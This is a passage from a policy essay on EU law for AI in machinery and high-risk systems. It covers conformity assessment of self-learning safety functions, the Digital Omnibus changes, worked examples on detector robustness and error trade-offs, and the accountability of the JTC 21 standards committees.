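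The rule could be temporary, because the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B. Good standards and better risk assessment methods would remove the two main reasons for keeping machine learning in Part A.

Lawmakers thought that "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which contains the text Parliament adopted that April. The old list of riskier machinery was based on how people used a product or how critical its protective function was, but lawmakers added self-learning safety functions because of how the technology works.

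Some governments would have preferred a shorter list. In comments to the Council of the European Union in March 2022, Denmark accepted Part A as a compromise but said it could support reducing it further, since lawmakers could add products later if the evidence justified it. Waiting for evidence is sensible for a new type of saw but riskier for software, because a company can install the same faulty model in thousands of vehicles before the first accident.

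### Does a frozen model count?

The Regulation does not make clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that learned from data during development but no longer changes. This matters because most AI systems in use are of this kind, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out.

The lawmakers' reasons support a broad reading of the rule, since a frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. But they also wrote that the rule should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions. That exclusion does not clearly cover a frozen network, which can no longer learn but whose behaviour nobody programmed in the ordinary sense.

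The drafting history gives weak support for a broad reading. *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) describes a proposed amendment that would have limited the rules to AI capable of evolving "during regular operation", but those words do not appear in the final category. Intertek also favours a reading based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns, though as a testing company it would gain work from a broad reading.

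The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that Part A excludes frozen networks, because they do not evolve by themselves. But on that reading, Part A might cover almost nothing. Annex III of the Regulation forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Few safety functions could keep learning under that restriction.

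For the factory vehicle whose camera and neural network detect people, the likely consequences of each reading are:

| Reading of "self-evolving" | Detector sold separately | Detector built in by the vehicle's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Includes frozen models | Notified body | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Only models that keep learning | Notified body, unless standards cover everything | Maker assesses itself |

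The difference is greatest for the built-in detector, because factory vehicles are not on either list. A detector sold separately would fall under Part B as a device that detects people, so it would still need a notified body until suitable standards existed.

The narrow reading would also affect whether the vehicle's detector must meet robustness requirements. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the need for a notified body is linked to whether the AI Act applies. A safety component is high-risk under the Act only if the product requires outside assessment. If the vehicle doesn't require it, the detector is not high-risk, and the robustness requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law will not apply to the detector either.

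Manufacturers complain that they have to design products without knowing how the Regulation's scope will be interpreted. The *Joint industry position* on its AI and cybersecurity rules argues that safety functions are deep in a machine's architecture, so a different interpretation can lead to a different design. The complaint is fair, since replacing a neural network with a laser scanner late in development could mean redesigning much of the vehicle.

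Industry also asked lawmakers to postpone the outside assessment of AI in machinery. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected that a delay would create more uncertainty and probably lead to machines that break the rules. A delay would at least have given the Commission time to decide what the category includes. But the manufacturers' argument supports a clear definition more than it supports letting them assess the detectors themselves.

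The Commission's guide to the Regulation should help, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's machinery expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including ones on cybersecurity and seat belts. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, little more than two months before the Regulation applies.

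### How does this compare with the AI Act?

A manufacturer of a self-learning safety function for machinery has to use a notified body whether or not it follows standards. Under the AI Act, by contrast, makers of CV-screening or credit-scoring software can always assess their own products, and facial recognition companies can do so if cited standards cover all the requirements.

Part of the difference is easy to defend, because machines can kill people and machinery law already had notified bodies. But data dependency and opacity are also problems in credit scoring, where a mistake may be harder to notice than a collision. A lack of standards is one of the reasons machinery law requires outside assessment, whereas under the AI Act it does not affect who assesses a credit-scoring system.

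Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that other regulated products do not automatically need a notified body because they contain high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards and do its own assessment, it can still do so. A toy maker, for example, may avoid using a notified body for an AI safety component once there are standards to follow. Recital 20 does not extend this option to products in Part A of the machinery list, which never had it.

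### What did the Omnibus change for machinery?

Annex I to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into the product laws.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 on robustness will not apply directly to the factory vehicle. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

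The amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* give Parliament and the Council two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another two. The Commission would therefore need to adopt the act by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension. No draft seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers can use those cited or adopted under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. This currently helps very little, because the only cited AI Act standard concerns quality management, and machinery law will not include the matching requirement until the Commission adopts the delegated act.

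The Omnibus did not change the list in Part A. In April 2026 the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that a notified body must assess the products on that list. A manufacturer whose machine has a valid type-examination certificate under the old Directive can keep that certificate and obtain a supplementary one covering only AI safety.

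### Was moving machinery a good idea?

The main argument for the move is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws for one machine. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The move also lets machinery specialists adapt the requirements to machines. For example, a miss by the vehicle's detector is dangerous only if the vehicle cannot stop in time, so a rule for the detector should account for speed and braking distance.

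The AI Act already let manufacturers combine much of the work, which weakens the argument about double assessment. They could include AI risks in their existing risk assessment and quality system, and follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The Omnibus itself lists several of these options for the products that remain in Section A.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), ETUC argues against removing machinery from the AI Act. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, so the driver has to brake instead. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC argues that the removal leaves workers without clear AI safeguards until August 2028, and that standards cannot fill a gap in the law.

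The complaint about the waiting period is overstated, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all Section A products, so they would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if it had stayed there. Some AI rules in the Machinery Regulation itself also apply from January 2027. For example, the control systems of self-evolving machines must allow data on safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. But this data is only for authorities that ask for proof of conformity, so it might not help the forklift driver find out what went wrong.

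ETUC has a stronger case about the later risk. If the Commission misses the 2028 deadline, the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply in the meantime. The Commission could also meet the deadline with a text that is weaker on robustness than Article 15. The meaning of "consistent" protection is open to some dispute, especially because Article 15 contains no number to compare it with.

### Limiting what the network can do

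A manufacturer that cannot prove a network robust can limit what the network can do. The Machinery Regulation already requires this to some extent. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A mechanical stop or a conventional position monitor can keep a robot arm inside its work area, whatever movements it learns.

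This helps less with what a machine fails to notice. A vehicle can stay in its assigned aisle and still hit someone standing there.

To deal with that, the designer can let the network plan the vehicle's route but give the job of stopping to a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller. Suppose the controller also limits the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared:

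- distance before braking: 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m
- distance while braking: 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m
- distance covered by a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, over the total of 1.3 seconds: about 2.1 m

The vehicle must therefore start reacting when a person is about 3.3 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error. None of these figures depends on the network. The designer can estimate the failure rate of the scanner, controller and brakes from component data, as with the light curtain on a press. If the network plans a poor route, the vehicle stops more often than it should and the owner loses some production.

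The safeguard also limits how fast the vehicle can usefully travel. At 3 metres per second, the required distance rises to about 7.6 metres, and in a busy warehouse something will nearly always be that close. The manufacturer might want to shorten the scanner's range whenever the network classifies the aisle as empty. But the network's output would then affect when the vehicle stops, so the network would be part of the safety function and the manufacturer would have to show that it was reliable after all.

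ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies uses of AI in much this way. The most demanding use is making decisions within a safety function, as when a camera network triggers the brakes. AI outside the safety function can still affect it indirectly, for instance by driving towards people so often that the scanner intervenes far more often than its designers expected. If the designers separate the AI from the safety function well enough to rule out any effect, they do not need special safety methods for the AI itself.

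The report also groups AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to them, need additional methods, or do not yet know any adequate methods. It describes measures such as a supervisor that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series builds on it, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither the report nor the series is a harmonised standard, so following them gives no presumption of conformity.

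Machinery law gives manufacturers a reason to choose the supervised design. If the network only plans the route and the scanner protects people, the network does not ensure a safety function, so Part A should not apply to it. That is probably a good incentive, but it could also discourage manufacturers from using a camera that would protect people better than the scanner, for example by recognising someone on the floor below the scanner's beam.

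### What if there is no safe state?

The supervised design works for the vehicle because stopping is nearly always safe. There are exceptions even in machinery, such as a forklift that might drop a raised load if it brakes too hard.

Medical triage has no equivalent to stopping a machine. Suppose an emergency department has one doctor, who spends 20 minutes with each patient, and software that decides the order. Moving a patient from fourth place to first makes three other people wait 20 minutes longer. If the software ranks everyone as urgent, the doctor has the same queue and no guidance on whom to see first. If the hospital switches the software off, a nurse has to rank the patients. That may be the best fallback, but it takes time and the nurse can make mistakes too.

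A conventional rule could still help, such as always sending patients with dangerously low oxygen levels to the front of the queue, whatever the software recommends. This protects people with known warning signs, but the hospital presumably bought the software to find seriously ill patients whom simple rules miss, and the safety of those patients depends on the learned part.

Credit scoring has the same difficulty. A bank that rejects every doubtful application protects itself from losses but may deny a reliable borrower a home. If it approves them all, some people will take on debts they cannot repay. A rule can cap the size of a loan, and staff can review borderline cases, but neither helps an applicant whom the system wrongly scores as a clear rejection.

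In such uses, the provider must show that the learned part performs well under changed conditions, because no simple device can make its mistakes harmless. Triage software that is also a medical device may get an outside assessment, because the Omnibus requires its provider to follow the assessment procedure in medical device law. But the AI Act requires no outside assessment for credit scoring, where the engineering safeguards are weakest.

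### Can notified bodies assess machine learning?

Outside assessment is useful only if the assessor can judge the system. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to have staff with technical knowledge and "sufficient and appropriate experience" for each kind of product it assesses. As of 2025, few machines seemed to use learned safety functions, so few people can have much experience certifying them. No public figure seems to exist for how many machinery notified bodies employ people who can examine a neural network.

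The AI Act's system for designating notified bodies is more specific. Under the Omnibus, designations will use codes for types of AI technology as well as for products, so that a body's designation matches its skills. Machinery bodies are designated under the Machinery Regulation instead. National authorities could test these bodies' AI skills in a similar way, and should probably do so before they issue the first certificates.

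Lawmakers seem to have expected a shortage elsewhere too. The Omnibus lets bodies already notified under the product laws in Section A assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply, so the bodies will need a full AI Act designation by then to continue.

Outside assessment has a mixed record, as the PIP fraud and the joint inspection of chainsaws and vehicle lifts showed. Cost is also a concern because about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. The Regulation requires notified bodies to consider small firms' needs when setting fees, but properly examining a neural network will still take expensive specialists.

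Even so, a competent body could find problems that a manufacturer has missed or prefers not to see. It could check whether near-identical pictures appear in both the training and test data, which would make the results look better than they are. It could also collect its own test scenes. If a person detector misses 1% of people, a test on 300 new and independent scenes has about a 95% chance of catching at least one miss:

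1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A test of that size is feasible and would expose a poor detector. But it would include far fewer than the three million scenes needed to support the failure rate for performance level d, so the notified body would still have to rely on a conventional safeguard for the lowest failure rates.

Without a standard, each notified body also has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Manufacturers can choose their notified body, so a strict body may lose business to a lenient one. Machinery notified bodies already agree on "recommendations for use", which they are updating for the new Regulation. They could use one to set a minimum number of independent test scenes and the conditions those scenes must cover, without waiting for the robustness standard.

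## Who decides how much robustness is enough, and who answers for a bad standard?

A notified body decides how much risk other people must accept when it sets a limit on misses. A committee does the same when it defines an "appropriate" level of robustness, as does a company that picks its own threshold because no committee has set one.

Suppose a border camera compares arriving travellers with a watchlist. Of the 50,000 people who pass it every day, five are on the list. The border authority can choose how closely a face must match before an officer stops someone:

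| Setting | Travellers wrongly stopped per day | Listed people missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Close match required | 50 | 1 |
| Looser match accepted | 500 | 0.2 |

With the looser setting, officers catch four more listed people every five days. They also wrongly stop 450 more travellers every day, or about 560 for each extra person caught. An engineer can measure both kinds of error, but whether the extra catches justify the extra wrongful stops depends on whether the list contains suspected terrorists or people with unpaid fines, and on what officers do with the people they stop.

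Who gets wrongly stopped also matters. If a group that makes up 10% of travellers accounts for half of the 500 wrong stops, each of its members is nine times as likely to be wrongly stopped as anyone else, even though the overall error rate is still 1%. Poor light makes the choice harder, because the authority then has to accept more misses, more wrong stops or the cost of better cameras.

Machinery committees have always made choices like this. Physics alone can't determine how often a press may be allowed to fail dangerously, and guard distances based on old body measurements may protect some workers less well than others. But these choices were usually narrower, because everyone agrees that a crushed hand is a harm, and making a press safer mostly means spending more money or running it more slowly. With the border camera or CV-screening software, reducing one kind of error often increases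 another that hurts different people. Some of these harms are also breaches of fundamental rights, a subject in which engineering committees have little experience.

The letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry into the AI standards, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also notes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

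### Private standards as part of EU law

Two judgments of the Court of Justice largely determine the legal position of these committees. The first, *James Elliott Construction*, began when an Irish builder sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, over crushed stone used under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. Repairs cost the builder about €1.55 million. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

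In October 2016 the judges ruled that they could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. They relied heavily on the Commission's control over the process, including its duties to keep the work under "detailed monitoring" and to confirm, before citing a standard, that the final draft complies with the law.

The judges also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken the contract. A company that follows a cited standard can therefore be presumed to comply with EU law and still be found in breach of its contract with a customer.

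The second case began in 2018, when two organisations that campaign for open access to the law, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, mainly because standards bodies hold copyright in these texts and sell them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law.

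The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards but reads the judgment narrowly. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because they have no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman was less sure, pointing out in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

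Under the Commission's interpretation, anyone can now ask for EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management. If the robustness standard one day contains a limit for hiring software, a rejected applicant will be able to read that limit, but may never find out which other limits the committee considered or who argued against them.

### How much power can the EU delegate?

EU law has limited delegation to private bodies since the 1958 *Meroni* case. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could review against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make economic policy.

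Legal scholars disagree about whether this rule applies to harmonised standards. Some say it doesn't, because the EU has not delegated any power. In their view, private bodies write voluntary documents, and only the Commission can give them legal effect. Others say the rule does apply, because few companies can in practice ignore a cited standard, and the Commission often lacks the expertise to second-guess a committee. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would probably happen in standardisation.

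Both sides can cite *James Elliott*. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which makes it harder to call them merely private documents, but it did so partly because the Commission supervises them. The advocate general in that case described the system as a "controlled" delegation of legislative power. The Court has not directly decided whether the *Meroni* limits apply.

The Court of Justice has generally been fairly permissive about private standards. In 2022 it upheld an EU tobacco law that uses ISO methods to measure what cigarettes emit. Dutch campaigners had objected that smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that the testing machine leaves open, so people inhale more than the machine measures. The Court ruled that lawmakers could refer to ISO standards, but that the methods could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them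 in the Official Journal.

The *Meroni* objection seems stronger for AI robustness than for most machinery, because the less the law settles, the harder it is to argue that a committee only fills in technical details. A committee that turns "adequate distance" into 120 mm has to work from the length of a hand or foot and the position of a blade. To define "appropriate" robustness, however, a committee has two sentences of instructions and must choose among the people who might be harmed.

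### Who writes the AI standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and reported in January 2025 that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies. A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

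Both figures could be right, because the two counts used different methods and categories. CEN and CENELEC do not publish their experts' affiliations, so the campaigners had to compile their own list, in which they grouped consultants with industry. The Commission relied on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. It covered nationality, gender and the interests people represented, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably answer "independent" to the question about interests.

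Moving eight such consultants into the other group would reverse the majority. If 55% of the 143 people come from companies and consultancies, that group has about 79 members and the other has 64. After the move, the counts would be 71 and 72.

Some groups may also have been more likely than others to answer the questionnaire. The Commission did not give the response rate, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot use. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on who takes part, and that the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so it could not easily refute the complaint that industry dominates. Publishing the experts' affiliations would largely settle the argument about how many come from industry.

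A headcount would still be a poor measure of influence, because an engineer who works on a draft every week has more say than someone who joins one call a month. Civil society holds some important positions in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

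These organisations receive public money for standards work, but it has to cover every sector from toys to AI. The European Commission puts the annual averages at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. ETUC's grant could pay for two or three senior engineers at a large AI company. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for these groups.

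### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

The Commission had already answered some of its questions that January. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a "key principle" for standards organisations and pointed to the code of conduct that participants must respect. That code is an odd choice of evidence, because it tells participants not to reveal other people's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission also said it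 was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025, she wrote that this position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

In February 2026 the Commission was more cautious. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but said it could not interfere with technical content that complies with the law. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how companies and authorities apply the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

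The Commission rejected copying the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that sell AI systems and deprive the committee of much of its expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. A committee could keep every engineer from Microsoft and still publish where they work. The Commission also objected that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need assessing. That concern applies more to publishing working documents, which could compete with the standards the organisations sell, than to publishing a list of employers.

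The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed the results before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions that it does not have to follow.

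The outcome is a reasonable defence of the Commission's conduct, which is what an ombudsman examines, but much weaker evidence about the standards themselves. By the date of the decision, the Commission had cited only one standard under the AI Act, on how companies organise quality management. It has not yet had to review a finished standard that sets an error rate for a border camera.

### Should experts choose the error rate?

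The Commission and CEN-CENELEC have a strong practical case for letting technical committees set robustness limits. Lawmakers cannot set a limit for every kind of AI system and revise it whenever the technology improves. People who build and test the systems know which limits are achievable, and a limit that no system could meet would in effect be a ban. The committees' decisions are also not final, because others can intervene through the public enquiry, the Commission's review and formal objections.

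Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin object that committees privately make political choices that look technical. The safeguards come late in the process, when a small organisation has to persuade dozens of specialists to reopen a compromise they spent years reaching. The public enquiry is open to everyone, but commenting usefully on a false match rate takes time and statistical knowledge that most affected people do not have.

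The Commission's final review is also a weaker check on political choices than on technical faults. Reviewers can see that an optional password leaves a security requirement unmet. But if a committee decides that 500 wrong stops a day are acceptable at a border, reviewers have to judge that figure against the word "appropriate". They could reject an extreme figure, or one that discriminates against a group, but most plausible figures would pass.

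In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose standards that require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy than standards bodies can decide the moral questions locally. Standards bodies could answer these questions themselves, but they lack democratic legitimacy. They could also write down only what everyone already agrees on, as they have usually done, but this leaves the hard questions to companies and can create a false sense of safety.

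For the border camera, such a standard could require the supplier to publish both error rates at several settings, for each lighting condition and each major group of travellers. The interior ministry would then choose a setting and defend it in parliament. This would work well because a minister would be answerable for the choice, and a newspaper or court could use the published figures to challenge it.

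Hiring is a harder case because the employer would choose the setting, while the applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in it. A company with 500 applications for one job may not mind losing some good candidates if the software saves it a week of reading. Disclosure would help regulators, unions and researchers put pressure on bad employers, but only if the figures are public and somebody uses them. Uses like this need a minimum level of performance as well as disclosure, so the question of who sets that minimum remains.

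Dividing the decision between standards committees and a public authority seems more sensible than leaving it all to either. Committees are well placed to define the tests and report what current systems can achieve. When a limit mainly affects how harm is distributed between groups of people, a public authority should set it and give reasons. The AI Act does not require this division, but the Commission could set some of these limits in its standardisation requests, which so far contain almost nothing on robustness.

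### Who pays if the standard is wrong?

A company that follows a bad standard remains responsible for its product, and *James Elliott* shows that customers may still have a claim. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software, including AI systems. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data without proving that the producer was at fault. Complying with a voluntary standard is not in itself a defence, but it may help persuade a court that the product was not defective.

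Those rules would help a pedestrian hit by a vehicle whose detector failed. They do not cover a lost job or a humiliating stop at the border. People harmed in these ways have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law, usually against the employer or authority that used the system. They may not know that software was involved, let alone that a standard allowed its error rate. The Commission proposed separate rules to make some legal claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

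The people who wrote or approved the standard are much harder to hold to account. A claim against CEN or CENELEC would have to rely on national law, and they would respond that the standard was voluntary and the Commission had approved it. The Commission is liable under EU law only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. Such a breach is harder to prove when the law gives the Commission more discretion, and the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of robustness gives it a lot. The likely consequence of a bad robustness standard is that the Commission restricts or withdraws its citation, which protects future users but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

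### Why isn't the Commission writing its own rules?

If the Commission adopted common specifications, it would be responsible for the decision. It would have to consult the AI Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and win the support of a committee of member states. Parliament could scrutinise the text but could not veto it. This process would be more accountable than a vote among standards bodies, but still less accountable than ordinary legislation.

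In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications for the time being. It said it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it remained committed to JTC 21's work. It also said that any alternative had to be ready when the rules took effect, then due in August 2026. Six months would have been very little time to write specifications for ten areas.

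Lawmakers have since postponed the main rules to December 2027, so lack of time is a weaker excuse. But the Commission would face the same lack of agreed tests and shortage of experts as the committee, so waiting is defensible for robustness as a whole. It could more easily specify how to report error rates for one use, such as facial recognition at entrances, because it would not have to settle what robustness means for every AI system.

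*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises two further problems. Unresolved copyright questions make it hard to keep common specifications both freely accessible and compatible with international standards. Adopting many of them before the EU reforms its standards system could lead to fragmented rules. Both concerns are reasonable, but the second is less persuasive for robustness because there is no cited standard for a common specification to conflict with.

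The Commission's alternative is guidance, and the AI Act already requires it to write guidelines on the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. In them, the Commission can give worked examples, explain how it reads "appropriate", and encourage national authorities to ask for the same evidence. A small maker of CV-screening software would probably find that very useful.

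But guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The stadium company from the earlier examples could follow all of it and still need a notified body for its facial recognition system. An inspector can depart from the guidance with good reasons, and the courts decide what the law means. Guidance also doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy. If the Commission published a suggested error rate, cautious companies would treat it almost as a rule, although neither the member states nor Parliament had to approve it.

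### What would the proposed reforms change?

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law responds to some of the complaints about JTC 21. According to EUbusiness, it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements and create repositories where people can read cited standards for free, as the Court's 2024 ruling implies. Adach also lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation among the proposal's topics.

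How much this improves accountability depends on the details. A duty to publish affiliations and minutes would answer most of the complaint to the Ombudsman, but an annual report on inclusiveness would change little. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies.

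The proposed interim documents would help companies sooner, but fewer people may have had a chance to object to the contents. That risk is minor for a logging format but more serious for a threshold used to determine who gets stopped or hired. An interim document that sets such a threshold should at least list the choices that remain unsettled.

A separate proposal would extend common specifications to more product laws. A March 2026 note from the Council of the European Union lists seven regulations the proposal would amend, including the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act, which already has its own procedure for common specifications, is not among them.

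The Commission is also planning a European Product Act to update the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance. According to a June 2026 briefing by EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, the plan's main concerns are outdated rules and unsafe products ordered online from outside the EU. Some governments want to keep standardisation in a separate law. CEN-CENELEC's paper *European Product Act* also favours two legal acts, but supports revising the rules in parallel so that they fit together.

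Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new standardisation law, while JTC 21 is already working on robustness under the 2012 rules. The Commission could act sooner. Its request for the AI standards expires in February 2027, and when it extends or replaces the request, it could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish the experts' affiliations and explain the choices behind any threshold they set.
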